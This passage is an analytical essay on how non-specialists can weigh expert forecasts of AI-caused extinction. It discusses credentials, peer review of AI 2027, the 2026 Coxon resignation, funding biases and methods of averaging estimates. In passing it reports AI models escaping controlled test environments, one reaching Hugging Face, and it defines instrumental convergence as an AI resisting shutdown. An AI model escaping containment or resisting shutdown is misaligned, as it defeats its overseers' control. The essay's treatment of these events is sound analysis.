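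Ballantyne considers three excuses that trespassers might offer, and he thinks each seldom works. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is fair to say about astrology, but outsiders are bad at judging which fields are worthless. An engineer who assumes that political science is irrelevant to takeovers, or a philosopher who assumes the same about machine learning, would need to learn a good deal about that field to be sure.

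Trespassers may also say that their own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne answers that anyone who believes this should explain why informed people still disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal, need such an explanation, and so does anyone who calls human extinction impossible.

Ballantyne expects one of the most common excuses to be that a skill learned in one field carries over to another. This does happen. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target after some of them had learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. But the new task was almost the same as the old one. Predicting elections and predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence have much less in common, and even a skill that carried over fully would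 not supply the missing evidence. This limits the claims of both superforecasters and writers whose main qualification is that they have studied how to reason well.

Ballantyne proposes that experts either learn the other field or make narrower claims. For example, they can say what would follow if that field's experts were right. The RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician did roughly this when they asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left open whether it would try. A reader can give such a claim more weight than a guess by the same people about the overall risk.

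Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith reads him as telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who decides what the lanes are. That is hard to answer for AI catastrophe, because a field that claimed the subject would first have to show that it knew something about it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they add that outsiders must know whom to defer to, and must take those people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. An outsider who writes about AI risk without engaging with machine-learning research would fail this test, and so would a machine-learning professor who dismisses the risk without reading the arguments for it.

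### When the argument replaces its author

Yudkowsky, who has no degree, has argued that someone who can fully assess an argument has almost nothing left to learn from its author's standing. He calls this argument "screening off" authority, and explains the term with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time while it is running. If we know only that it is night, we should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once we know the sprinkler is on, we should raise that to 90%, and also learning that it is night shouldn't change the figure, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

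He thinks expert opinion works in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see them come to believe it. Someone who hears only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist. Someone who has the arguments, and can judge them, doesn't need that inference:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

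Yudkowsky grants that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely. An expert is more likely to know about evidence that an argument leaves out, and some steps are hard to judge without decades of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and he says that in that case the algebra outweighs Jaynes's authority.

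How much a credential should matter to someone who can only partly assess an argument depends on how good that person is at spotting flaws. Suppose that 50% of arguments from credentialed authors are sound, compared with 20% from other authors, and that a reader accepts 90% of the sound arguments they read. These figures are invented, as are those that follow. If the reader also accepts 40% of flawed arguments, the chance that an accepted argument is sound is

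credentialed author: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

other author: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

The table repeats the calculation for better and worse readers.

| Share of flawed arguments the reader accepts | Sound, if the author has the credential | Sound, if not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the reader can't tell good from bad) | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 40% | 69% | 36% | 33 points |
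| 5% | 95% | 82% | 13 points |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 3 points |

The credential adds about 30 percentage points for readers who can check little or nothing, and almost nothing for those who rarely miss a flaw. So Yudkowsky is right about ideal readers, but people who look for a degree first may be right that they need that information.

Even readers who are poor at judging arguments should usually give their own assessment more weight than the author's degree. On the same figures, a reader who accepts 40% of flawed arguments should put the chance that an argument is sound at 14% if a credentialed author wrote it and the reader rejected it, and at 36% if an outsider wrote it and the reader accepted it.

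Readers who overrate their ability to check arguments are more likely to be misled. If they think they accept only 5% of flawed arguments but actually accept 40%, they will be 82% sure of an outsider's argument when they should be 36% sure. The error is smaller with a credentialed author, where they will be 95% sure when they should be 69% sure. Good prose makes the problem worse because it helps flawed arguments get past readers who are confident they would notice the flaws.

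A credential matters less where it is a poorer guide to soundness, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest it is for AI catastrophe. If 25% of credentialed authors' arguments were sound, instead of 50%, the reader who accepts 40% of flawed arguments should be 43% sure of an argument they accept from a credentialed author and 36% sure of one they accept from an outsider. Nobody has measured the real figures for forecasts of AI catastrophe or for their critics' arguments.

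One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that global warming involves so many observations that amateurs will do even worse by checking the evidence themselves than by trying to pick the right authority. The case for AI catastrophe involves fewer measurements and more premises stated in plain language, so a patient amateur can get further with it, but will still have to trust someone about what happens inside a model during training.

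The thesis also assumes that authors believe their forecasts because of the arguments they publish, which was largely untrue of AI 2027. In the comments under *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, habryka, a contributor to the project, thought the timeline model had probably shaped the beliefs of almost no one involved. Kokotajlo thought this understated the model's influence, but said that the team had mostly used it as a sanity check while writing the story, and would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

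Finding every fault in the model would therefore refute only part of the case for 2027. The rest was the forecasters' judgement, which they couldn't fully write down. To assess that judgement, a reader still needs to know who the forecasters are and how often they have been right. The same problem applies to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which relies on redacted evidence.

### Would a journal have caught the errors?

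Readers who can't check an argument themselves can rely on someone else to check it. In peer review, a journal's editor asks specialists, usually anonymous, to examine a paper and request changes before the journal agrees to publish it. In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique of AI 2027 excellent. He said the episode vindicated his long-held view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

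AI 2027 already had a formal model, and titotal found the errors in that model. The model helped because critics could run it backwards to see whether it gave absurd results for 2022, which they couldn't do with an essay. But it also made the forecast look more scientific than it was. titotal, whose work Cowen praised, had published the critique as a blog post under a pseudonym, without any journal's approval.

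Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, took Cowen to mean that AI 2027's authors should have submitted their work to a journal, and called the idea absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote about a critique by a capable stranger, who had examined the model in detail, shared the code behind the graphs and given the authors a chance to respond. Mowshowitz considers traditional peer review "completely broken", and thinks that most other claims about AI's future would fail faster than AI 2027 did if anyone examined them as closely.

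He also pointed out a weakness in the alternative. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course when the work kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Public criticism of this kind reaches famous forecasts after the public has heard their claims. Mowshowitz advises authors who want peer review to earn it by attracting views, but that doesn't help people who see a forecast before it has been reviewed.

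A commenter defended journals by arguing that an independent editor would have found reviewers for AI 2027 before publication, and the authors would have had to satisfy them. Few people who read AI 2027 will ever read titotal's critique. Most readers have neither the time nor the knowledge to check pages of technical appendices, and are likely to take their length as a sign that the authors know what they are doing. The commenter conceded that peer review is slow and needs reform, but noted that it doesn't stop anyone from criticising a paper later.

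The way the team sought feedback supports the commenter. Dozens of people, and perhaps hundreds, commented on drafts of the scenario. The team also sent the timeline write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but one of the write-up's authors thinks almost none of them looked at it, whereas a journal would have assigned someone to read it. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, but the team had mainly asked them to estimate the model's inputs, not to criticise its structure. Nobody raised titotal's objections. The same author estimated that the timeline model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

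A competent referee would probably have noticed that the time-horizon curve reaches infinity, since a short calculation shows it. The bug in the code was harder to find. Even titotal saw only its strange results, and a referee who never ran the code might have missed it.

Journal review would also have taken time. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its tournament in October 2022 and released the results in 2023, but the paper by Karger and colleagues didn't appear in the *International Journal of Forecasting* until 2025. A two-year delay would have pushed the AI 2027 scenario to the spring of 2027, about when its superhuman coder was due to arrive. By then the team would have replaced its timeline model at least once. By contrast, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) appeared less than three months after the scenario. The team had already updated its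 model before titotal finished, though most of the objections still applied.

The tournament also shows that authors can release their results quickly and still have them reviewed. The Institute's report circulated for about two years during the journal's review, and anyone could use its results. But peer review doesn't protect early readers from a paper's mistakes, so authors have to say clearly which parts nobody else has checked. The AI 2027 team added its disclaimer about intuitive judgement only after the scenario had spread.

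Peer review can confirm only some aspects of a forecast. Referees could check how Karger and colleagues collected and analysed estimates of extinction risk, but not whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was closer to the truth. The researchers acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can predict about unprecedented events. Peer review has a similarly modest role in American courts. Goldman explains that since 1993 judges have considered it as one of four criteria for admitting scientific testimony, none of which is necessary or sufficient.

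Peer review would have suited AI 2027 better than it suits most forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the model's faults were in its equations and code, which a referee can check. Its authors could have had most of the benefit without a journal by paying a sceptical outsider to criticise the model before they published it, but they paid the critic titotal only afterwards.

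## Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe?

Almost any physicist could have checked AI 2027's equations. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is harder to referee, because an expert in any one of the fields it draws on can assess only part of it.

| Part of the forecast | Knowledge that bears on it | What that knowledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will be dangerously capable | Machine learning, forecasting | What the AI will do then |
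| Whether developers can control its goals | Machine learning, especially alignment research | How far results from today's models carry over |
| Whether it could escape and gain power | Computer security, military strategy, economics | Whether it would try |
| Whether it could kill everyone | Biology, nuclear weapons, climate science | Whether it could get hold of the means |
| Whether people would stop it in time | How companies and governments behave | How much time they would have |
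| How likely all of this is together | Forecasting | The facts about each step |

Hubinger's job qualifies him to discuss whether developers can control an AI's goals. Vermeer's team at RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone, and Lifland has a record of forecasting near-term events well. Each of them deserves more attention on that one subject than on the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the figure journalists quote.

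### What Jacob Coxon could testify to

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had spent about three years on pretraining, which CTV News describes as the stage when models absorb vast quantities of data. Most of that time was at OpenAI, where his projects included GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He therefore knew how companies make these models, but his job was not to control them or to test their security.

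His post made several claims, which call for different kinds of knowledge. He wrote that the people who make AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Few people are better placed than a colleague to know whether they believe this, and Marcus, who rejects the forecast, considers the claim about their beliefs the most important part of the thread. Hubinger publicly agreed within hours. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, then backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

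The belief is less widespread than Coxon's wording suggests. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the ten years to 2036, not the four to 2030. Coxon told TIME, in an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, that many more people at OpenAI were there just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes. Still, his testimony and Hubinger's show that some senior people at these companies sincerely fear extinction. This matters because critics had often dismissed such talk as marketing.

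Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He was in a position to know, but he offered little evidence. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to do so later. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Public evidence supports the charge better. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its own safety policy in February, and that one of its models escaped a controlled test environment in April.

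His predictions were further removed from his work. He expected superhuman systems that could soon "hack anything" and transform any field overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Someone who has watched models improve from inside an AI company is worth listening to on whether they will keep improving. But whether medicine or farming could change overnight depends on laboratories, regulators and harvests, and he had no special knowledge of those.

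He added that no other human activity is as dangerous. In response, Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* pointed to greenhouse gas emissions and a current war involving the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Ranking these three dangers requires estimating nuclear and climate risk, which people don't learn to do by training language models.

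Marcus wrote at the time that some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative, and some was outside Coxon's expertise, but that the media rarely separate the three. He sees little reason to think that people at AI companies understand how the world works beyond their technical field. This limits how much their opinions can prove, but it doesn't make those opinions wrong.

The size of the audience had little to do with credentials. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, and Lichtenberg reports that his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes this to the public having turned against data centres by September 2026, and to the way beliefs can spread through a "cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing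 it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

### The attacks on him

Some critics tried to discredit Coxon instead of answering his arguments. One called him an entry-level employee, which Marcus finds absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks the warning is badly misguided, grants in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon is "the real thing technically", having won a silver medal at the mathematical olympiad and studied mathematics at Cambridge.

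Goertzel's own objection is that Coxon was already worried about AI when he joined OpenAI, and took the job partly to change the industry from within. Goertzel says that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021, and that in 2022 he received about $20,000 from a scholarship programme funded by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is effective altruism's largest donor. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is now "online gossip".

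A scholarship doesn't prove what its recipient believed. But if Goertzel is right that Coxon was already afraid when he arrived, Coxon's fear is weaker evidence than it seemed, because fear is stronger evidence when it comes from something a person saw inside a company. The objection doesn't weaken Coxon's report of what his colleagues think.

Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, on the conservative site RedState, later repeated a claim that a public relations firm had helped Coxon, although he had denied having outside help. The claim came from Pirate Wires, whose post SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a web forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that the firm represents many prominent AI safety figures and was booking Coxon's interviews. If the sources are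 right, readers should be more careful about Coxon's account of his own campaign, but Hubinger and Benton still confirmed his main claim about Anthropic.

### Does working in the industry help?

Senator Bernie Sanders said that when the experts themselves warn of AI catastrophe, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. The science writer Philip Ball quotes this with dismay in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But according to the article's subheading, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

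Ball's best evidence is Coxon's appearance on CNN. When asked how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to an OpenAI model that had got out of a sealed test that summer and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ball says he could have improvised that story without inside knowledge. Coxon had acknowledged that he wasn't revealing secrets. Ball also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%.

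These are fair complaints about two people, but they don't show that industry work makes anyone's judgement worse. Ball gives no count of predictions, and one of his examples, the forecast by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, hasn't reached its deadline. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport gives a clearer example of a failed forecast. He recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. But in the 2022 tournament, AI experts underestimated AI progress by less than superforecasters did. Not all of those experts worked in industry, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness to the technology makes forecasts worse.

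Insiders also see evidence that others can't. METR studied Anthropic's internal data before concluding that the company's public risk report had understated its acceleration. An outsider who relied on that report would have been misled. But this advantage mostly helps insiders judge how fast AI development is moving. No company has private data on how a superintelligence behaves, because nobody has built one.

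An outsider can sometimes interpret an event better than the people close to it. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that in the Hugging Face episode OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. She calls this a failure of security, whereas Coxon takes it as a sign of worse to come. The two readings are compatible, because an AI that looks for security gaps is dangerous mainly when companies leave them, and a company in a race may leave more. Judging how often that will happen requires expertise in companies at least as much as expertise in neural networks.

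### Yudkowsky's missing degree

Yudkowsky's critics doubt that he understands how to train a model, which even hostile critics agreed Coxon could do. They say he struggles with basic concepts in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and can't defend his technical claims clearly when specialists press him. Someone who earns a degree has had years of mistakes corrected by people who know the subject, and a self-taught writer with a loyal audience may miss that. His critics add that he is just as confident about other subjects, such as Japanese monetary policy, where they think events proved him wrong. They also think he should face more scrutiny than an ordinary blogger because he wants governments to halt an entire technology.

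How much knowledge of deep learning matters depends on the step of the argument. MIRI's claim that training will give an AI goals nobody intended is about deep learning, so a weak grasp of the field would be a serious handicap. But people don't need to know how networks are trained to assess the claim that humans would lose to something far better than them at science and war.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a reader can find a credentialed person to say almost anything, so it's more sensible to look at the balance of expert opinion. Many eminent scientists share his concern, and Hinton, who disagrees with him about a good deal, doesn't dismiss him for lacking technical training. His defenders add that anyone who deferred to the field between 2005 and 2015 would have heard that superintelligence was too far off to think about, and that the field has since moved towards his views.

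This reply does show that Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is no reason to ignore the danger, since a reader can take it seriously on the word of Hinton or Bengio without trusting Yudkowsky about anything. But Hinton can share Yudkowsky's worry without vouching for his competence in deep learning, and he doesn't share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. A reader deciding whether the risk is higher than Hinton estimates, as Yudkowsky claims, has only Yudkowsky's arguments to go on.

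Some ways of rejecting those arguments are better than others. Marcus recalls that the New York Times Book Review dismissed Yudkowsky and Soares's book by likening it to Scientology. His own review, in the Times Literary Supplement, took the details of the argument seriously, and his objections would be just as strong if two professors had written the book.

### Scientists with every credential disagree

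Academic training doesn't settle the matter, because people who have it disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates that run from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist with a doctorate and a university post, so a lack of education can't explain his near-certainty, even if it explains Yudkowsky's. Averaging the three estimates would be pointless, because authors pick them to show how wide the range is.

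The two sides still disagree after the events of 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Pachocki published his own concerns for humanity in September. In the same weeks Mitchell attributed the Hugging Face episode to poor security, and Goertzel called the uproar over Coxon "ridiculousness".

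Some of Yudkowsky's defenders find the disagreement among experts alarming in itself. They argue that nuclear physicists understand reactors and so don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside one, whereas a deep division over whether a machine will kill everyone means that nobody understands the machine. I think this is an equally strong objection to LeCun's 0% and Yampolskiy's near 100%, and a strong one, but it doesn't support any particular figure in between.

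### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

One possible reason for the split is that many AI scientists have never studied the case for catastrophe. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew few of the core ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to acquire resources and resist being shut down. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. The respondents fell into two camps, which saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

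This weakens the case for citing machine-learning professors as authorities on extinction just because of their field. A scientist who has never heard of instrumental convergence hasn't rejected the argument that depends on it. But the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes people worried. People who already fear AI read more about it, and people who find the arguments silly soon stop reading, so the same pattern would appear even if the arguments persuaded nobody.

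The 2022 tournament is some evidence against the simple explanation. Its sceptics spent months hearing the case for worry and hardly changed their forecasts. Most of them were superforecasters rather than AI scientists, so the result may not apply to Field's respondents.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the premises behind disagreements about existential risk by type. Beliefs about cause and effect were at the root of 40% of the disagreements but made up only 29% of the premises. Forecasts were at the root of 26% but made up 11% of the premises. Values accounted for 11% of the roots and definitions for 4%, both less than their share of premises. If this is right, the two sides mostly share values and definitions but expect different things to happen. More knowledge could in principle settle such disputes, but it would have to be about systems that don't exist yet.

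### Who joins, and who gets paid

AI safety specialists can be more alarmed than other people who know just as much, because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people think about AI, and 900 put the chance of catastrophe at 1% while 100 put it at 20%. Their average is 2.9%. If half of the worried people go into AI safety and only one in a hundred of the others do, the field has 59 members. A survey of them would give an average of about 17%, almost six times that of the original group.

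Companies that build AI can have the opposite bias, though Anthropic is a complicated case because it recruits people who worry about AI to build it.

The other common suspicion is that the warnings are motivated by money. Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory is that frightened governments will write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk called Coxon's thread part of a "psy op". Musk was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, who had noticed that the accounts spreading the thread in its first minutes belonged to people in overlapping funding networks. Two of the main donors, Moskovitz and the Skype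 founder Jaan Tallinn, have also invested in Anthropic. Crozier (2026) makes a similar charge about other organisations in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

The financial links matter when a reader counts how many people hold a view, because ten groups with the same donor are not ten independent opinions. The same applies to ten videos that one campaign encouraged. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to spread the message that AI could wipe out humankind.

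The money theory doesn't explain where the fear came from, though, because the fear is decades old and predates the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger made this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying it is "demonstrably false" to call extinction a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Marcus makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes the warnings are sincere but have made AI companies richer, since each new one leads investors to "toss in billions more". If he is right, that is a reason to regret the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false.

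Coxon had financial reasons both to speak out and to stay quiet. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He kept his OpenAI shares, which would gain value if his warning made AI look powerful and lose value if it led to a halt. He has also said he may go into independent commentary, where fame helps. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but he could still be mistaken, as sincere people often are.

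People who offer reassurance about AI also have money at stake. Sacks invests in technology, and Musk owns a company that competes with Anthropic. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose optimism Fortune (2025) contrasts with Amodei's gloom, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Sceptics in industry have at least as strong a financial conflict of interest as the charities that warn of AI risk, whose budgets are tiny compared with a chipmaker's revenue.

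### Judging the critics by their own rules

Few critics meet the standards they set for others. Marcus says that alarmed forecasters know nothing about how war works, but his doctorate is in cognitive science. His confidence that humanity would survive a hostile superintelligence needs support from people who study weapons and disease, and the RAND team provided only some of it. Ball objects that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air", yet the claim that industry work makes people less reliable comes with no figures. Forlini wants documents from Coxon, but she could reasonably ask the companies for documents too, since Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

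LeCun won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, which makes him an authority on what they can learn but gives him no special knowledge of pathogens, governments or military strategy. If Hinton is outside his field when he puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, so is LeCun when he puts it at 0%, because that estimate requires him to be sure that at least one step in the chain leading to catastrophe will fail.

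Alarmed writers break the same rule when it suits them. Sanders cited Hinton's Nobel Prize as a reason to listen to him, but Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award together for the same research, so that award lends as much weight to LeCun's dismissal as to Hinton's warning.

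## How much weight should a reader who is not a specialist give these forecasts?

Equally distinguished scientists disagree about the risk, so a non-specialist reader needs a rule for choosing among them or combining their views.

Cotton-Barratt (*Deferring*, 2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view over your own, or instead of taking the time to form one. People may defer because they think the other person knows better, as a patient does with a doctor. They may also defer because others expect them to go along, as drivers do when they obey a speed limit they think is too low. Readers of forecasts defer for the first reason, and citizens have to defer for the second if a government acts on a forecast.

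### One vote among many

Ben Garfinkel argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for such deference and often warns against it. In a footnote, he suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject, which he considers a better but "still far-from-optimal" rule. He cautions that some of these people deserve more weight than others, and that the group may lean towards high estimates because of who chooses to join it.

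For the experts in the 2022 tournament, this rule would have given a few per cent, which was also Garfinkel's estimate. Correcting for selection would lower that figure, but nobody knows by how much.

Epistemic modesty is a stricter rule, under which your own opinion is just one vote among those of everyone as trustworthy as you. The note *Epistemic deference* points out that a modest person averages many views, whereas a deferential person can follow just one person. For example, someone who believes whatever Yudkowsky believes is deferential but not modest.

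According to Richard Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the same forum as Garfinkel, defends modesty for "virtually all" beliefs. On this view, if a thousand other people are as trustworthy as you are, your own opinion gets about a thousandth of the weight, and you should almost never base an important decision on it. Lewis accepts this conclusion, though Ngo expects most people to find it counterintuitive. It should trouble a newcomer to AI risk less than a researcher, because a newcomer has less of an independent view to give up. Deciding whose opinions to count is harder, because no single field covers the subject.

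Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks experts and institutions often leave problems unsolved because nobody involved would gain by solving them, and that an outsider can sometimes notice this and do better. For example, when an ordinary light box didn't relieve his wife's winter depression, he filled their home with far more light than the standard treatment uses. They could find out within one winter whether the brighter lights helped. The case for trusting your own judgement over the experts' is weaker when you can't discover that you were wrong, as with extinction.

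When combining several people's forecasts, it is safer to average their final figures than their estimates for each step. Ngo imagines two advisers to a college applicant, one who expects her to get into MIT and regret going, and one who expects her to be rejected but thinks she would have loved it. Averaging their answers to each question gives her a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, which neither adviser believes in. The same can happen with AI. If one forecaster gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, and another gives 10% and 90%, both put the overall risk at 9%. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 50%, and so a risk of 25%.

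A forecast adopted from someone else is also hard to update. *Dangers of deference* (2022) explains that people who adopt another person's opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't revise it correctly when evidence arrives. Hubinger published his 10% figure without a derivation, so a reader who adopted it in September 2026 had no way to work out in November how far METR's report on Anthropic should move it.

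### Original thinkers and calibrated ones

Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, was the critic who told Garfinkel that people who break new ground can be expected to have mixed records. In the comments under Garfinkel's post, he called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than others who have thought about the subject. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, because he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

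Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. He said the people he was writing for already took AI risk seriously but still needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, called Ngo's position "overly research-centric". Researchers look for new ideas, but a funder deciding today whether to move money from pandemic prevention to AI needs probabilities. Ngo answered that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, the error would rarely change whether a grant was worth making.

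Shah thought the differences were far larger than that. He had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. If so, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Shah's own figure was below 50%, so on his view the same work matters in more than half of all futures, which makes it at least 5,000 times as valuable. Shah became less sure of the 99.99% figure during the discussion, but even 99% would leave a fifty-fold difference.

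The gap is that large only if the funder relies on one person's estimate. If a funder trusts Shah and Yudkowsky equally, takes Shah's figure as exactly 50%, and averages their estimates, pandemic work matters in about 25% of futures. That is half its value on Shah's view, a far smaller drop than 5,000-fold.

Ngo answered that Shah was borrowing one number from Yudkowsky and ignoring the rest of his outlook. Yudkowsky apparently also thought that money could do little to make AI safe, so a funder who shared all his beliefs might not move the money after all. Ngo would rather work out what each worldview recommends and then combine the recommendations. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to how much you trust it, and uses them on the decisions that matter most to it. A donor who gives Yudkowsky's worldview a fifth of the votes might spend a fifth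 of the money as that worldview recommends.

Calibration matters less on this approach, because an overconfident adviser may still rank the options in the right order. Ngo gives most credit to predictions that were novel and roughly right. He notes that a worldview in which people should never believe extreme claims will be right far more often than wrong, but the harm from one or two misses could outweigh the benefit of all its successes.

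Shah thought this a reasonable way to defer but said the weights still matter a lot, since cutting someone's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. He also questioned Ngo's preference for thinkers with strong, coherent worldviews, because many popular science books are coherent but wrong. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview only about a 15–20% chance of being right.

The parliament is better suited to a foundation than to a newspaper reader. It requires judging how well each thinker's past advice would have worked, and Ngo admits that there is much less data on advice than on predictions. A voter also cannot divide a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to halt AI development, among several thinkers. Ngo's case for original thinkers is a good reason to read Yudkowsky but a poor one for adopting his probability, and on that narrower point Garfinkel and Shah have the better argument.

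### Four estimates and three averages

A reader who accepts Garfinkel's rule still has to decide what "average" means. Suppose four forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 95%, 10%, 3% and 0.4%. These figures are invented, but published estimates vary at least as widely.

The mean is the sum divided by four, and the median is halfway between the middle two. A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so that 95% becomes 19 and 10% becomes 0.111. Multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root gives their geometric mean:

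(19 × 0.111 × 0.0309 × 0.00402)^(1/4) ≈ 0.127

Converting this back to a probability gives 0.127 ÷ 1.127, or about 11%.

| Method | All four | Without the 95% | Without the 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 4.5% | 36% |
| Median | 6.5% | 3% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 11% | 2.3% | 29% |

With all four forecasters included, changing the method changes the answer by a factor of four. Dropping the most worried forecaster changes it by a factor of two to six. The choice of method therefore matters about as much as the choice of experts, although reports of an "average expert estimate" seldom discuss the method at length.

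Each method fits a different idea of why the forecasters disagree. The mean makes sense if one of them is right and the reader cannot tell which. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if all four are reading the same evidence, each with some error. The median suits a reader who distrusts extreme answers, whether high or low. A researcher could test all three methods on past questions about rain or elections and keep the most accurate one, but there are no past questions about human extinction to test them on.

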